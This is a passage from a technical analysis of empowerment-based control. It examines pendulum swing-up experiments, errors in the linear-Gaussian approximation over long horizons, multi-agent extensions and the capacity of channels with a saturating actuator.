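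$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \Delta t\,\omega_k, \qquad \omega_{k+1} = \omega_k + \Delta t\left(\tfrac{g}{l}\sin\phi_k + u_k\right)$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $l$ is the length of the pendulum. The sine is the only nonlinear term. A push changes the velocity at the end of its own step, the angle one step later, and the pull of gravity in the step after that. With one or two steps, no push affects the sine term, so the channel matrix is the same for every starting state and the empowerment landscape is flat. Empowerment needs at least three steps to vary with the starting state.

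In the third step, gravity acts at the angle that the pendulum reached after two steps. The first push has shifted this angle by $\Delta t^2 u_0$. Replacing the sine with its tangent gives

$$T = \Delta t\begin{pmatrix} 2\Delta t & \Delta t & 0\\[2pt] 1+\tfrac{g}{l}\Delta t^2\cos\bar\phi_2 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar\phi_2 = \phi_0 + 2\Delta t\,\omega_0 + \tfrac{g}{l}\Delta t^2\sin\phi_0$$

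where $\bar\phi_2$ is the angle after two steps without any pushes. The top row holds the effects on the final angle, and the bottom row those on the final velocity.

The paper's final version of this matrix omits the common factor $\Delta t$ that appears in the preceding equation, and so does the four-step matrix. Omitting it has the same effect as dividing the power limit by $\Delta t^2$, which roughly doubles the limit at a time step of 0.7 and multiplies it by 100 at 0.1. If the program that produced the paper's results used the matrices as printed, the reported power values are not comparable across time steps.

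Only one entry of the three-step matrix depends on the starting state, and only through $\cos\bar\phi_2$, so all states that would coast to the same angle in two steps have the same approximate empowerment. With $g/l = 1$ and $\Delta t = 1$, for example, a pendulum passing through the bottom at $\pi/2$ radians per unit of time gets the same score as one balanced at the top, because by this rule both are upright two steps later. Such states form long ridges in the landscape instead of isolated peaks. The four-step matrix, which Salge and colleagues used for their controller, also depends on the coasting angle after three steps. It distinguishes these two pendulums because the moving one has passed the top by then.

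The same example shows that the update rule is crude at this step length. A real pendulum moving at that speed has only about 60% of the energy it needs to reach the top.

### The controller and its swing-up

Salge and colleagues simulated the pendulum at 100 steps per second, with slight damping that the empowerment model ignored, and started it hanging at rest. At each step the controller did the following:

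1. It listed an odd number of evenly spaced pushes, from full strength one way to full strength the other, with zero in the middle. Full strength was the square root of one action's share of the power limit $P$.
2. For each push, it predicted the state of the pendulum after half a second of applying that push continuously.
3. It computed the empowerment of each predicted state from the four-step matrix.
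4. It applied the push with the highest score for a hundredth of a second, then started again.

The horizon was half a second, chosen to capture the system's nonlinearity. A horizon of a single simulation step produced a similar swing-up with sharper turns.

In the run that the authors plot, the pendulum accelerated at full strength in one direction until it could rise no further, then did the same in the other direction, and kept alternating until it approached the top. It then slowed down and came to rest upright. The authors note that this is the best strategy for an underpowered pendulum, and nothing in the controller rewards reaching the top. They expect that if damping made the top unreachable, the pendulum would settle into the highest swing it could sustain.

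Empowerment in this run ranges only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits, so the agent cannot reliably signal even one binary choice from any state. The values are this low because the noise variance is set to 1, which for the angle means a sensor error of about 57 degrees. The controller still works because it uses only the order of the scores.

In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues point out that the pendulum passes through regions of lower empowerment after it has already been in better ones. The motor controls only the acceleration, so a moving pendulum cannot stay where it is, and sometimes every state within reach is worse than the current one. This helps the greedy controller, because the motion carries the pendulum out of local peaks in empowerment where it might otherwise stop. Salge and colleagues consider it an open question which systems have this property.

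### Three outcomes across power and time step

Salge and colleagues then varied both $P$ and $\Delta t$ between 0.1 and 1.5. Depending on the combination, the pendulum swung up and came to rest at the top, kept oscillating or spinning, or stayed at the bottom.

Changing $P$ changes the pendulum itself, because $P$ sets the motor's strength as well as the size of the probing actions. The time step $\Delta t$ affects only the empowerment calculation. At every power level tested, the pendulum came to rest upright with at least one time step, so the motor was always strong enough. Failures at the same power with other time steps therefore came from the empowerment landscape.

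With very short time steps, the empowerment landscape approaches a smooth, very shallow wave that peaks at the upright position, and the ridges that guide the pendulum disappear. With $g/l = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, the one entry of the three-step matrix that depends on the state varies by only 1% in either direction. Without the ridges, the greedy controller pushes the pendulum uphill until gravity balances the motor and holds it there, because swinging back would first lower empowerment. With slightly longer steps, the pendulum gathers enough energy to reach the upright position but may arrive too fast, overshoot and keep spinning.

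At the other extreme, a time step of 1.5 fills the landscape with fine stripes that mislead the controller. The paper concludes that a good time step must balance looking far enough ahead against keeping the approximation accurate.

Choosing the horizon is still difficult. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* tested a newer linear-Gaussian controller, which optimizes the nominal actions, on the same swing-up, and reports that it is very sensitive to the horizon and that a longer horizon does not always help. With empowerment as the only objective, the pendulum spent 23–59% of the time after the initial swing-up period within 0.1 radians of upright, depending on which of four sampling-based planners was used. Adding a simple reward for being upright raised this to 78–100%. The reward alone never produced a swing-up, because the planners almost never found a motion that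 earned it.

### Two states that change places

Salge and colleagues also compared empowerment landscapes for power limits of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. With a time step of 0.7, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position as the limit rose, and at the higher limits the pendulum stayed there. They call this an inversion of the landscape, meaning that one state scores higher than another at low power but lower at high power.

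The three-step matrix is simple enough to show how this happens. The following illustration takes $g/l = 1$, $\Delta t = 1$ and a noise variance of 1, and compares a pendulum at rest upright with one at rest hanging. It does not reproduce the published landscapes, for which the authors used four steps and gave no value of $g/l$. The two matrices are

$$T_{\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\2&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{hang}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

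Each column is the effect of one push. From the upright state, gravity reinforces the first push, which leaves the pendulum 2 units further round and 2 units faster. The second push has half that effect on both, so the two pushes move the outcome along the same line. From the hanging state, gravity cancels the first push's effect on the velocity. The first push changes only the final angle and the second changes only the final velocity, so the agent can set angle and velocity independently.

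The squared singular values are 10.53 and 0.475 upright, and 5.30 and 1.70 hanging. At low power, capacity depends only on the largest value, so it is higher in the upright state. At high power, both channels are used and capacity depends mainly on the product of the two values, which is larger hanging (9) than upright (5). The table gives the capacity in bits and the values from the printed formula, which leaves out the square.

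| Power limit $P$ | Upright | Hanging | Upright, without the square | Hanging, without the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 4.01 | 3.14 | 3.28 |

The ranking of the two states reverses near $P = 3.39$ with the correct formula, but near 2.32 if the square is omitted. At $P = 3$, the two formulas rank the states in opposite orders, so omitting the square can change what a controller does. Using four steps instead of three moves the reversal only slightly, from 3.39 to 3.36.

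The illustration goes further than the published landscapes in one respect. Salge and colleagues note in their 2013 survey that the upright position has high empowerment in all of them. The ridge around the hanging position is a local maximum, which is enough to hold a greedy controller that starts there.

### Does the reversal mark the end of being underpowered?

Salge and colleagues noticed that the ridge appeared at roughly the power the pendulum needed to reach any state without swinging back and forth. They suspected that the reversal reflected a real change in the system. In their survey, they suggest that an agent with a weak motor has to seek out states where small pushes have large effects, while an agent with a strong motor can stay at the bottom and use force when it needs to go somewhere.

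The illustration seems to support this. At the crossing, each of the three pushes has 1.13 as its share of the power limit. The controller's rule sets the full strength of a push to the square root of its share, which is 1.06, slightly more than the 1 needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

However, this match depends on the noise level. In the linear-Gaussian formula, the power limit and the noise variance matter only through their ratio, so the crossing is at 3.39 times the noise variance. If the variance were 0.01, the value Jung and colleagues used for their pendulum, the states would swap ranks at $P = 0.034$. Full strength would then be 0.11, and the pendulum would still be far too weak to lift itself. Whether a pendulum is underpowered depends on its motor, weight and length, not on the quality of its sensor. Tiomkin and colleagues observe a related effect, in which noise that enters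 during the motion reshapes the pendulum's empowerment landscape and changes its behaviour.

### Errors from the straight line

With a noise variance of 1, the crossing also lies where the linear approximation is poor. A first push that receives half of the power limit has a typical size of 1.3 and shifts the angle inside the sine by 1.3 radians, or 75 degrees. Under water-filling, the typical size is slightly larger in the upright state (1.44) and slightly smaller in the hanging state (1.27). The sine of 1.3 is 0.96, so the linear approximation overstates the change in gravity's pull by about a third. For a push twice as large, it overstates the change by a factor of five.

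The formula also ignores that the pendulum moves in a circle. At the crossing, the standard deviation of the final angle is 3.6 radians starting from the upright state and 3.1 starting from the hanging state, compared with 3.14 for half a turn. The linear model counts angles a full turn apart as different outcomes, but an ordinary angle sensor would give the same reading for both.

At still higher power, the hanging state's lead grows towards 0.42 bits according to the formula. In the three-step model that keeps the sine, the lead must shrink again. The gravity term cannot exceed 1 however hard the first push is, so with very strong pushes both states behave like a pendulum without gravity.

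The true capacity of the three-step model should reverse as well, so the evidence above does not show that linearizing the sine causes the reversal. When the noise variance is 0.01 and $P = 0.1$, the formula still ranks the hanging state higher, by 4.01 bits to 3.77. At these settings the first push typically shifts the angle by about 0.2 radians, and the sine is almost straight over that range. The typical linearization error is less than a tenth of the noise, which is too small to close the 0.24-bit gap.

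### Errors from the time step

The three-step model also introduces an error unrelated to the tangent. It holds the velocity and the pull of gravity constant during each step, although both change considerably in a unit of time when $g/l = 1$.

Over a single step, a frictionless pendulum may stretch a small patch of neighbouring states, but it preserves the patch's area. The update rule instead multiplies the area by $1 - \tfrac{g}{l}\Delta t^2$ near the upright state and by $1 + \tfrac{g}{l}\Delta t^2$ near the hanging state. In the illustration these factors are 0 and 2. The factor of 0 flattens the patch to a line, which is why the first two pushes have effects in the same direction near the upright state. With a time step of 0.7 the factors are 0.51 and 1.49. The hanging state gets its second strong channel partly from the spurious expansion of area.

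For small deviations, the motion has an exact solution that needs no such rule. Suppose the agent still makes three pushes, each held constant for one unit of time, but the pendulum moves continuously. The channel matrices become approximately

$$T_{\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix}6.31&2.22&0.54\\6.39&2.45&1.18\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{hang}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.57&0.96&0.46\\-0.77&0.07&0.84\end{pmatrix}$$

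The product of the squared singular values is now 18.8 upright and 1.9 hanging, so the upright state has both the larger product and the larger leading singular value. With a noise variance of 1, its empowerment is 3.28 bits at $P = 1$, compared with 0.76 for the hanging state, and 5.02 bits at $P = 10$, compared with 2.98. The upright state ranks higher at every power limit, so the ranking no longer reverses.

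The reversal in the illustration therefore comes from the time-stepping rule. The published ridge probably does too, since Salge and colleagues used the same rule with a step of 0.7, but how strongly the rule distorts their landscapes depends on their value of $g/l$. They attribute the trouble at long time steps to the linear approximation. The coarse steps are a separate source of error, which a program can easily remove by dividing each push into many short simulation steps while holding the push constant. This changes neither the number of columns in the matrix nor the horizon. Repeating the sweep this way would show whether the ridge around the hanging position remains.

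If it does not, the ranking by true capacity could still reverse at high power, because the matrices above are valid only for small deviations. An upright pendulum amplifies every push, so its outcomes soon spread beyond the range where the sine is approximately linear.

Settling that would take a calculation with the full dynamics, but only at the two resting states, so a slow method such as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm will do. It can run on a fine grid of push sequences that extends several standard deviations in each direction. To impose the same limit on the mean square, the program would multiply each sequence's weight by $e^{d_v - \beta\lVert a_v\rVert^2}$ instead of $e^{d_v}$ and adjust $\beta$ until the mean squared size equals $P$. The noise and horizon should stay fixed while $P$ rises, and the sensor should treat angles a full turn apart as equal. If the two curves cross, a second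 run with less noise would test the paper's explanation, because a crossing that marks where the pendulum stops being underpowered should stay at the same power.

### Estimating the matrix from 625 samples

A robot may not come with equations from which to derive the matrix. Salge and colleagues therefore tested whether they could recover it from simulated trials. In each trial the agent applied four pushes, and the program recorded the final angle and velocity. With the pushes in a table $F$ (one row per trial) and the outcomes in a table $G$, the least-squares estimate is

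$$\hat T = (F^{\mathsf T}F)^{-1}F^{\mathsf T}G$$

which is the transpose of the channel matrix in the notation used here. The authors made 625 trials for each starting state, with a time step of 0.7 and $P = 0.1$, and chose the pushes in two ways. The regular set contained every combination of five strengths over four steps. In the random set, each push was a random number between full strength one way and full strength the other.

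The regular samples closely reproduced the landscape computed from the equations. The random samples produced a very noisy landscape, but the low region around the hanging position was still recognizable. A pendulum controlled using the noisy landscape left the bottom but usually failed to balance at the top. Salge and colleagues recommend regular sampling when there is a choice.

The difference is surprisingly large. At this power, full strength is only about 0.16, so the pendulum responds almost linearly, and a few dozen random trials without measurement noise should be enough to find the matrix. The reason may be that the printed formula has no constant term for the state the pendulum reaches without any pushes. This does no harm in the regular set, where positive and negative pushes cancel exactly, but random pushes cancel only approximately, so the regression attributes part of the missing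 constant to them. With 625 trials of this strength, a final angle of 1 radian without pushes would typically cause an error of about 0.4 in each entry of the angle row, whose true entries lie roughly between 0 and 1.5. Subtracting the outcome of a trial without pushes from the other outcomes would remove this error. If the data were already corrected this way before the regression, the noise must have another cause.

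The low power also means that the success of the regular samples shows only that regression can recover a matrix where the linear approximation already holds. With such small pushes, a fitted channel matrix and a tangent one are nearly the same. At $P = 5$, a full-strength first push would shift the angle by more than a radian before the last step, and the two matrices could differ considerably.

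### How well the landscapes match the Monte Carlo ones

Salge and colleagues compared their landscapes with those from Jung's sampling method. Their method was clearly faster, taking under a second where Jung's took days. They did not try to express the speedup as a ratio because the two methods compute slightly different quantities.

The sampling method used horizons of one, two or three 0.2-second steps, so the longest was 0.6 seconds. The linear-Gaussian landscapes used power limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with time steps of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. Even with the three-step matrix, their horizons would be 1.5, 2.7 and 3.9 seconds. The sampling method also uses a fixed list of actions, while the approximation limits the mean square of the actions.

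Most peaks and troughs coincide, and the two controllers swing the pendulum up along similar paths. Both methods give low empowerment to the hanging position and high empowerment to the upright position and to a route leading there. The authors consider this route particularly important because the greedy controller could not reach the top without it.

The agreement is qualitative, and the paper acknowledges this when it says that the methods can be compared for particular choices of parameters. The match was obtained by adjusting two settings until the pictures looked alike, so it cannot show that the approximation is accurate at a given noise level, horizon and action limit. It also does not test the reversal, which would require tracking the same pair of states with both methods as the power limit rises.

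One clear difference is that the approximation's landscape is flat with a single step, while the sampling method's is not. In the real pendulum, a push starts to change the angle, and with it the pull of gravity, before the step ends. This suggests that the flatness, too, comes from the update rule.

A method that does not linearize the dynamics also supports the upright position's high rank. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) trained neural networks to estimate a lower bound on empowerment for a pendulum with continuous torque. The resulting policy reliably swung the pendulum up, which the paper attributes to the agent having the most influence over the state when the pendulum is upright.

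## Unstable balance points and long horizons

An upright pendulum gets a high empowerment score because it amplifies every push. Over a long enough horizon, the same amplification carries the pendulum out of the range where the linear approximation holds. The longest horizon over which the approximation is valid therefore depends on how unstable the starting state is.

Tiomkin and colleagues (2024) treat this amplification as the main source of empowerment. They assume that the agent's actions and the disturbances are both small, and their nominal trajectory is the one the system follows without either.

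### Sensitivity and Lyapunov exponents

Tiomkin and colleagues base their analysis on a larger version of the channel matrix $T$. It contains the same products of Jacobians, but has rows for the intermediate states as well as the final one. Any block of this matrix defines a linear-Gaussian channel, whose capacity they call generalized empowerment. Generalized empowerment has three settings: how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and how long it observes the result.

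Ordinary empowerment considers all the agent's actions but only the final state. A variant in which the agent acts once and observes the whole trajectory that follows resembles causal entropic forcing, an earlier proposal in which a system moves to maximize the entropy of its future trajectories. However, this variant counts only the variety that the agent's action can produce.

If the agent acts once and observes one state far in the future, generalized empowerment depends on Lyapunov exponents. A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two infinitesimally close trajectories separate, in the definition used by *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*. With an exponent of $\lambda$, a tiny gap grows in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$. An agent can usually push the system in only some directions, so Tiomkin and colleagues restrict the exponents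 to the directions that an action can reach. They take the logarithms of the eigenvalues of

$$\Lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial a_0}\,\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial a_0}^{\!\mathsf T}\right)^{1/n}$$

and call them control Lyapunov exponents. Here $\partial s_n/\partial a_0$ is the effect of the first action on the state $n$ steps later. As printed, this formula gives twice the usual exponent per step, because the product squares the sensitivity. The power $1/(2n)$ would correct it, but the factor of two does not affect any ranking.

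The exponential growth rate $\lambda$ of an action's effect is a well-studied property of dynamical systems, and the corresponding singular value grows at the same rate. Once the effect is well above the sensor noise, each additional second of horizon adds $\lambda/\ln 2$ bits to the approximate empowerment.

The approximation remains nonlinear in the starting state, because each starting state has its own nominal trajectory and derivatives. For the pendulum, the effect of a small push grows exponentially near the top and oscillates near the bottom. A single linear model of the whole pendulum, built around the upright position, would predict the same growth everywhere, so the estimated empowerment would be the same in every state.

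### Three balancing tasks

Tiomkin and colleagues tested generalized empowerment with a greedy controller on three simulated systems.

The first was a pendulum with a 1 kg mass on a 1 m rod and a maximum torque of 1 newton metre, about a tenth of the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. The horizon was half a second. The pendulum started at the bottom and reached the top after about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment, and about 10 seconds with either the single-action trajectory measure or the control Lyapunov exponent. The controller then kept it upright with very small torques. Pushing at full torque in time with every swing would take nine half-swings, each lasting a second or more, so the two faster runs were close to the best possible.

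The double pendulum was harder to control because its motor acted only at the joint between the two links and its motion can be chaotic. Empowerment still peaked with both links upright, and the controller raised the pendulum from hanging to that position and balanced it there. The paper calls this result surprising because a motor at the middle joint cannot move the system in every direction.

In the last task, a motor pushed a cart carrying a pole. A 20-second plot in the paper shows the pole swinging from hanging to upright, and the listed settings are a 10 kg cart, a 1 kg pole 1 m long and a maximum force of 1 newton. These cannot all be right, because lifting the pole's mass by 2 m takes 19.6 joules, and a 1-newton force on that cart can add at most 0.6 joules per second to the swing, or 12 joules in 20 seconds. The run may well have worked with other settings, but nobody could reproduce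 it with the printed ones.

The pendulum landscapes resemble the value function that an optimal controller would derive from a reward for reaching the top, which is good evidence that they peak in the right place. The experiments don't compare the approximate values with the true capacity, so they don't show how accurate those values are elsewhere.

Tiomkin and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment leads an agent only to particular points in the state space, and they doubt that a greedy controller could manage anything as complex as a humanoid robot. They expect that the agent's limited power will prevent it from driving a system into runaway instability, but they leave the formal analysis to future work.

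### Why weak control favours the approximation

Tiomkin and colleagues argue that tasks with weak control are among the most interesting. A sufficiently strong agent can force a controllable system into any state, so it has little need for a measure of which states keep its options open. On this view, the measure is most useful to a weak agent, which has to use the system's own dynamics, and the linear approximation is also most accurate for such an agent because its pushes are small.

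The pendulum example supports this argument. Applying full torque throughout the half-second horizon turns an upright pendulum by about 0.15 radians and a hanging one by about 0.10. Over that range, the sine differs from its linear approximation by less than half a percent. The controller also relinearizes at every step, so errors in the predicted motion do not build up as the pendulum moves.

However, the argument also depends on the half-second horizon. In the linear model, the same weak torque held for 2 seconds would turn the upright pendulum by 26.6 radians, or more than four full turns, while the real pendulum would complete about one.

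### What happens over two seconds

An upright pendulum of length $l$ has an unstable direction, along which its angular velocity equals $\lambda = \sqrt{g/l}$ times its angle from balance. Small deviations in this direction grow exponentially at the rate $\lambda$, which is 3.13 per second for a length of 1 m. They double every 0.22 seconds, growing about 4.8-fold in half a second and about 520-fold in 2 seconds.

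The linearized model therefore predicts that a lean of 0.01 radians will grow to 5.2 radians after 2 seconds, with a speed of 16.4 radians per second. But the pendulum's position lies on a circle, and energy limits its speed. Without friction or further pushes, a pendulum falling from the top cannot move faster than 6.26 radians per second. After 2 seconds, it would be at 3.67 radians, just past the bottom, moving at 6.0 radians per second.

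The fall has an exact solution that shows how the error grows. If $x = \theta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ is the angle predicted by the linear model, and the initial lean $\theta_0$ is small, the true angle is

$$\theta = 4\arctan\frac{x}{4} \approx x - \frac{x^3}{48}$$

At a predicted angle of 1 radian, the error is only 2%, but it grows with the cube of the deviation. To keep the typical final deviation the same, the power limit would have to fall by a factor of about 520 for every extra second of horizon.

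Research on predictability has dealt with the same problem. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) points out that a Lyapunov exponent requires taking the initial separation to zero before taking time to infinity. In simple chaotic systems, the separation grows exponentially only while it is much smaller than the region in which the system moves. *Predictability* gives an example in which uncertainty soon stops growing because the available space is finite.

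Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues proposed a Lyapunov exponent for finite separations in *Predictability in the large*. This finite-size exponent is based on the time a separation of a given size takes to grow by a chosen factor, and it matches the usual exponent when the separation is small enough. For a pendulum falling from the top, the equivalent growth rate is 3.13 per second at first, 3.00 at 1 radian, 1.99 at the bottom and zero after a full turn. The channel matrix uses the initial rate for the whole horizon.

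### How many bits the growth adds

At a high signal-to-noise ratio, 520-fold growth adds $\log_2 520$, or about 9 bits, to the formula's result. To see how this affects a comparison of states, suppose that a sensor measures only the pendulum's angle, with Gaussian noise of 0.01 radians. Let the squared torque, added up over the horizon, have a mean of at most 0.01 in units of newton metres squared times seconds. A torque of 0.1 newton metres held for one second would use all of it. The linear-Gaussian approximation gives the following values:

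| Horizon | Typical final deviation from upright | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.026 rad | 1.5 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 1 s | 0.14 rad | 3.9 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 2 s | 3.3 rad | 8.4 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 3 s | 77 rad | 12.9 bits | 2.0 bits |

An angle sensor with this much noise can carry at most 7.25 bits, even if the agent can make every angle on the circle equally likely. The upright values for 2 and 3 seconds are therefore impossible. The hanging values are accurate, because the typical deviation there stays below 0.04 radians.

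The formula still ranks the upright state correctly above the hanging state, but it exaggerates the gap. If an agent used only a hundredth of its power limit over a 2-second horizon, the typical final deviation would be 0.33 radians. The linear model is accurate in that range and gives about 5 bits. The true capacity is therefore between about 5 and 7.25 bits, well above the hanging state's 1.7.

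*Mutual Information Rate* (Reinhardt, Tjalma and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of accuracy when it compared Gaussian estimates with an exact sampling method for a signal passing through a nonlinear response. The discrepancy grew as the response became more nonlinear. The paper studied the rate of information in continuing signals rather than capacity, so the size of the errors does not carry over to empowerment.

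### Disturbances also grow

The extra 9 bits depend on the sensor noise staying constant while the action's effect grows. Disturbances that enter during the motion also grow, because they pass through the same Jacobians as the actions. For this reason, Tiomkin and colleagues say in an earlier preprint of the 2024 paper that comparing states requires observation noise.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each action suffers an independent disturbance of variance $q$ and that the sensor is perfect. The noise covariance is then $\Sigma_z = q\,TT^{\mathsf T}$. If the actions can reach all $d$ dimensions of the state, rescaling gives

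$$MM^{\mathsf T} = \tfrac{1}{q}\,I, \qquad C = \frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{dq}\right)$$

The formula no longer depends on the starting state, so the landscape is flat. The pendulum of Tiomkin and colleagues fits this description because its disturbance enters as a torque. All the differences in its landscape come from the sensor noise.

*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* found a related cancellation in linear systems. With disturbances and a perfect sensor, capacity stays finite as the horizon goes to infinity, even if the system is unstable in every direction.

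A model with both kinds of noise gives more moderate scores. If torque disturbances with $q = P/100$ are added to the pendulum in the table, its upright score levels off at about 3.3 bits instead of rising without limit. The hanging score at 2 seconds barely changes, and the ranking stays the same. Including realistic disturbances limits the exaggeration, although the linear model still predicts impossible angles. With much smaller disturbances, the score can exceed the 7.25-bit ceiling again.

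### Which comparisons go wrong

The approximations often rank an unstable state and a stable one correctly within the same simple system, as they do for the pendulum, because the unstable state gives a weak agent more options. A controller that only has to choose between moving towards the top and away from it can tolerate a large error in the estimated difference in empowerment.

The formula can fail when the other state offers many options without instability. Suppose a robot could instead use a freely moving hand, with a typical displacement of 25 cm in each of two directions and sensor noise of 1 cm. For a linear arm, the capacity is 9.3 bits. If the hand's range is the same at both horizons, the formula ranks the hand above the upright pendulum at 2 seconds (9.3 bits to 8.4) but below it at 3 seconds (9.3 to 12.9). The second ranking is wrong because the pendulum's true capacity never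 exceeds 7.25 bits.

The formula also distorts comparisons between two unstable states. A 0.5 m pendulum falls away from balance at a rate of 4.43 per second, compared with 3.13 for the 1 m pendulum. The formula adds about 1.9 bits to the difference between them for each extra second of horizon, even after both have reached the limit of what the sensor can distinguish. The shorter pendulum may still truly rank higher, but the size of its lead has little to do with what the agent can control.

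Long horizons also distort comparisons close to the balance point. Without any pushes, an exactly upright pendulum stays where it is, so small deviations from its nominal trajectory grow at the fastest rate for the whole horizon. A pendulum that is already falling soon leaves the region of fastest growth. Over 2 seconds, a very small early push along the unstable direction grows 520-fold from the exact balance point, 190-fold if the pendulum starts 0.01 radians off it, and only 12-fold at 0.05 radians. This creates a narrow spike in the empowerment landscape at the balance point. An agent whose pushes can easily correct a lean of 0.01 radians has almost the same options there as at the balance point, so the spike exaggerates the difference. The peak stays at the upright position because the pendulum is symmetric, but it could shift in an asymmetric system.

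With an infinite horizon, the ranking would be almost useless. Neighbouring swings of a frictionless pendulum have slightly different periods, so they separate in proportion to time, which makes their Lyapunov exponent zero. Only the upright state and the trajectories that coast exactly to it have a positive exponent. The control Lyapunov landscape that guided the swing-up was informative because its horizon was only half a second.

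### Groups of agents

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends this method to several agents that affect one another. It linearizes the joint dynamics along the trajectory on which none of them acts. Each agent $i$ has a sensor matrix $C_i$, which selects the part of its own state that it tries to influence, and observation noise with covariance $R_i$. The probing actions of the other agents count as additional noise:

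$$\Sigma_i = R_i + \sum_{j\ne i} C_iT_{ij}\,\Sigma_{A,j}\,T_{ij}^{\mathsf T}C_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ maps agent $j$'s actions to agent $i$'s state, and $\Sigma_{A,j}$ is the covariance of agent $j$'s probing actions. The program applies water-filling to each agent in turn, with the others held fixed, and repeats until the covariances stop changing. At that point no agent can increase its empowerment by changing only its own probing distribution. Each agent then chooses its actual action assuming that the others do nothing.

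The paper first applies this to two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent controls the torque at its own hinge and senses only its own angle. The horizon is 1.3 seconds. If one agent is much stronger, it usually reaches the upright position and holds the weaker one back through the tendon. Agents of similar strength can reach the top together, though each then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent. When the right agent maximizes the left agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left agent can reach the top with torques that would otherwise be too weak.

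The other experiment simulates a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to align with their neighbours. Each agent controls its angular acceleration and senses its own heading. When the agents don't maximize empowerment, the flock converges on a common direction and they lose most of their individual control. When each maximizes its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, one agent is the leader and the others all maximize its empowerment. They align with each other, and the leader moves against them.

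These results, like those for the single pendulum, assume that the actions are small perturbations of the motion without control. With several agents, all their probing actions must be small together. The pendulum experiments vary the maximum torque of both agents, but the paper does not check whether the probing actions stay within the linear range. For a single 1 m pendulum, deviations can grow 58-fold in 1.3 seconds. A deviation of 0.01 radians would then reach a harmless 0.6 radians, but the linear approximation would predict 2.9 radians for a deviation of 0.05. The tendon changes these numbers and also lets one agent's amplified actions add to the other's noise. The formula is therefore likely to exaggerate an agent's empowerment most where its partner has little influence on it.

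## Actuators that saturate

A motor has a maximum force, and commands above it produce no additional force. The linear-Gaussian formula has no such maximum, because it limits only the mean square of the probing actions.

The pendulum controller of Salge and colleagues involves both kinds of limit. It never executes a push above full strength, but its empowerment calculation assumes Gaussian probing pushes. If these pushes share the power equally, full strength is one standard deviation, and about a third of them are stronger than the motor can deliver. Whether this affects the ranking depends on how much capacity the hard limit removes in each state.

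### The capacity of a channel with a peak limit

Radio transmitters also have a maximum amplitude, so communications engineers have studied this problem for decades. Suppose a single linear channel is rescaled so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the effect of an action must stay between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Then $\alpha$ is the largest possible effect, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

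In 1971, Smith proved that the best input distribution for this channel takes only finitely many values. *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* (Barletta and Dytso, 2026) reviews what is known about these values. When $\alpha$ is at most about 1.665, the best distribution uses only the two extremes, each half the time. Between 1.665 and about 2.9075, it also uses zero. The number of values grows overall with $\alpha$, though nobody has proved that it never falls. Barletta and Dytso show that a small change in $\alpha$ adds or removes at most one value, and that this can happen only at the centre of the range.

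The agent uses only finitely many inputs because of a condition on the relative entropy $d(x)$ between the outcomes of input $x$ and the average over all inputs, which the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm computes for each action. At the optimum, $d(x)$ equals the capacity for every input the agent uses and is no larger for any other allowed input. But $d(x)$ is a smooth (analytic) function that rises without limit outside the allowed range, so it isn't constant and can equal the capacity at only finitely many points in the range. With a limit on the mean square instead, the condition compares $d(x)$ with a quadratic function of $x$. A Gaussian input makes the two equal everywhere, so the agent can use every value.

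Although the best inputs are different, the capacities are almost the same when the effect is weak compared with the noise, as Shannon had already shown. At $\alpha = 1$, using the two extremes equally often gives 0.49 bits, and the formula with $P$ set to the square of the hard limit gives 0.50 bits.

No closed formula exists for the peak-limited capacity in general, but there are simple upper bounds. Thangaraj, Kramer and Böcherer (2015) derive several in *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels*. They start from the fact that any guess at the distribution of outcomes gives an upper bound, namely the largest relative entropy between the outcomes of an allowed input and the guess. Their guess is uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, with Gaussian tails outside. One choice of the weight in the tails gives a bound first found by McKellips:

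$$C \le \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{2\alpha}{\sqrt{2\pi e}}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is an effective number of distinguishable outcomes. It is one plus the width of the range, $2\alpha$, divided by 4.13 standard deviations of noise. The mean-square bound $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\alpha^2)$ also holds, and it is the tighter of the two when $\alpha$ is small. With a further refinement for values in between, the result is within 0.1 bits of the capacity at every signal strength. (The paper gives the signal power as $\sqrt{A}$, where $A$ is its symbol for the peak, but its formulas require $A^2$.)

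### When every state has the same limit

Suppose the only hard limit is on the command, the limit is the same in every state, and the system responds linearly within it. In a single channel, a higher gain then means a higher capacity under either a hard limit or a power limit, so the formula ranks two states correctly if their noise is the same. It overestimates the capacity of both states, however. If the hard limit is $\sqrt P$, the error approaches 1.05 bits as the signal grows.

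The error can differ when there is more than one channel. If the hard limit applies to the combined size of the inputs to two strong channels of equal gain, the results of Thangaraj and colleagues imply an overestimate of about 1.44 bits in total. That is 0.4 bits more than for a single strong channel, so the formula can wrongly rank a state with two such channels above a state with one, if the two-channel state's true capacity is lower by less than 0.4 bits.

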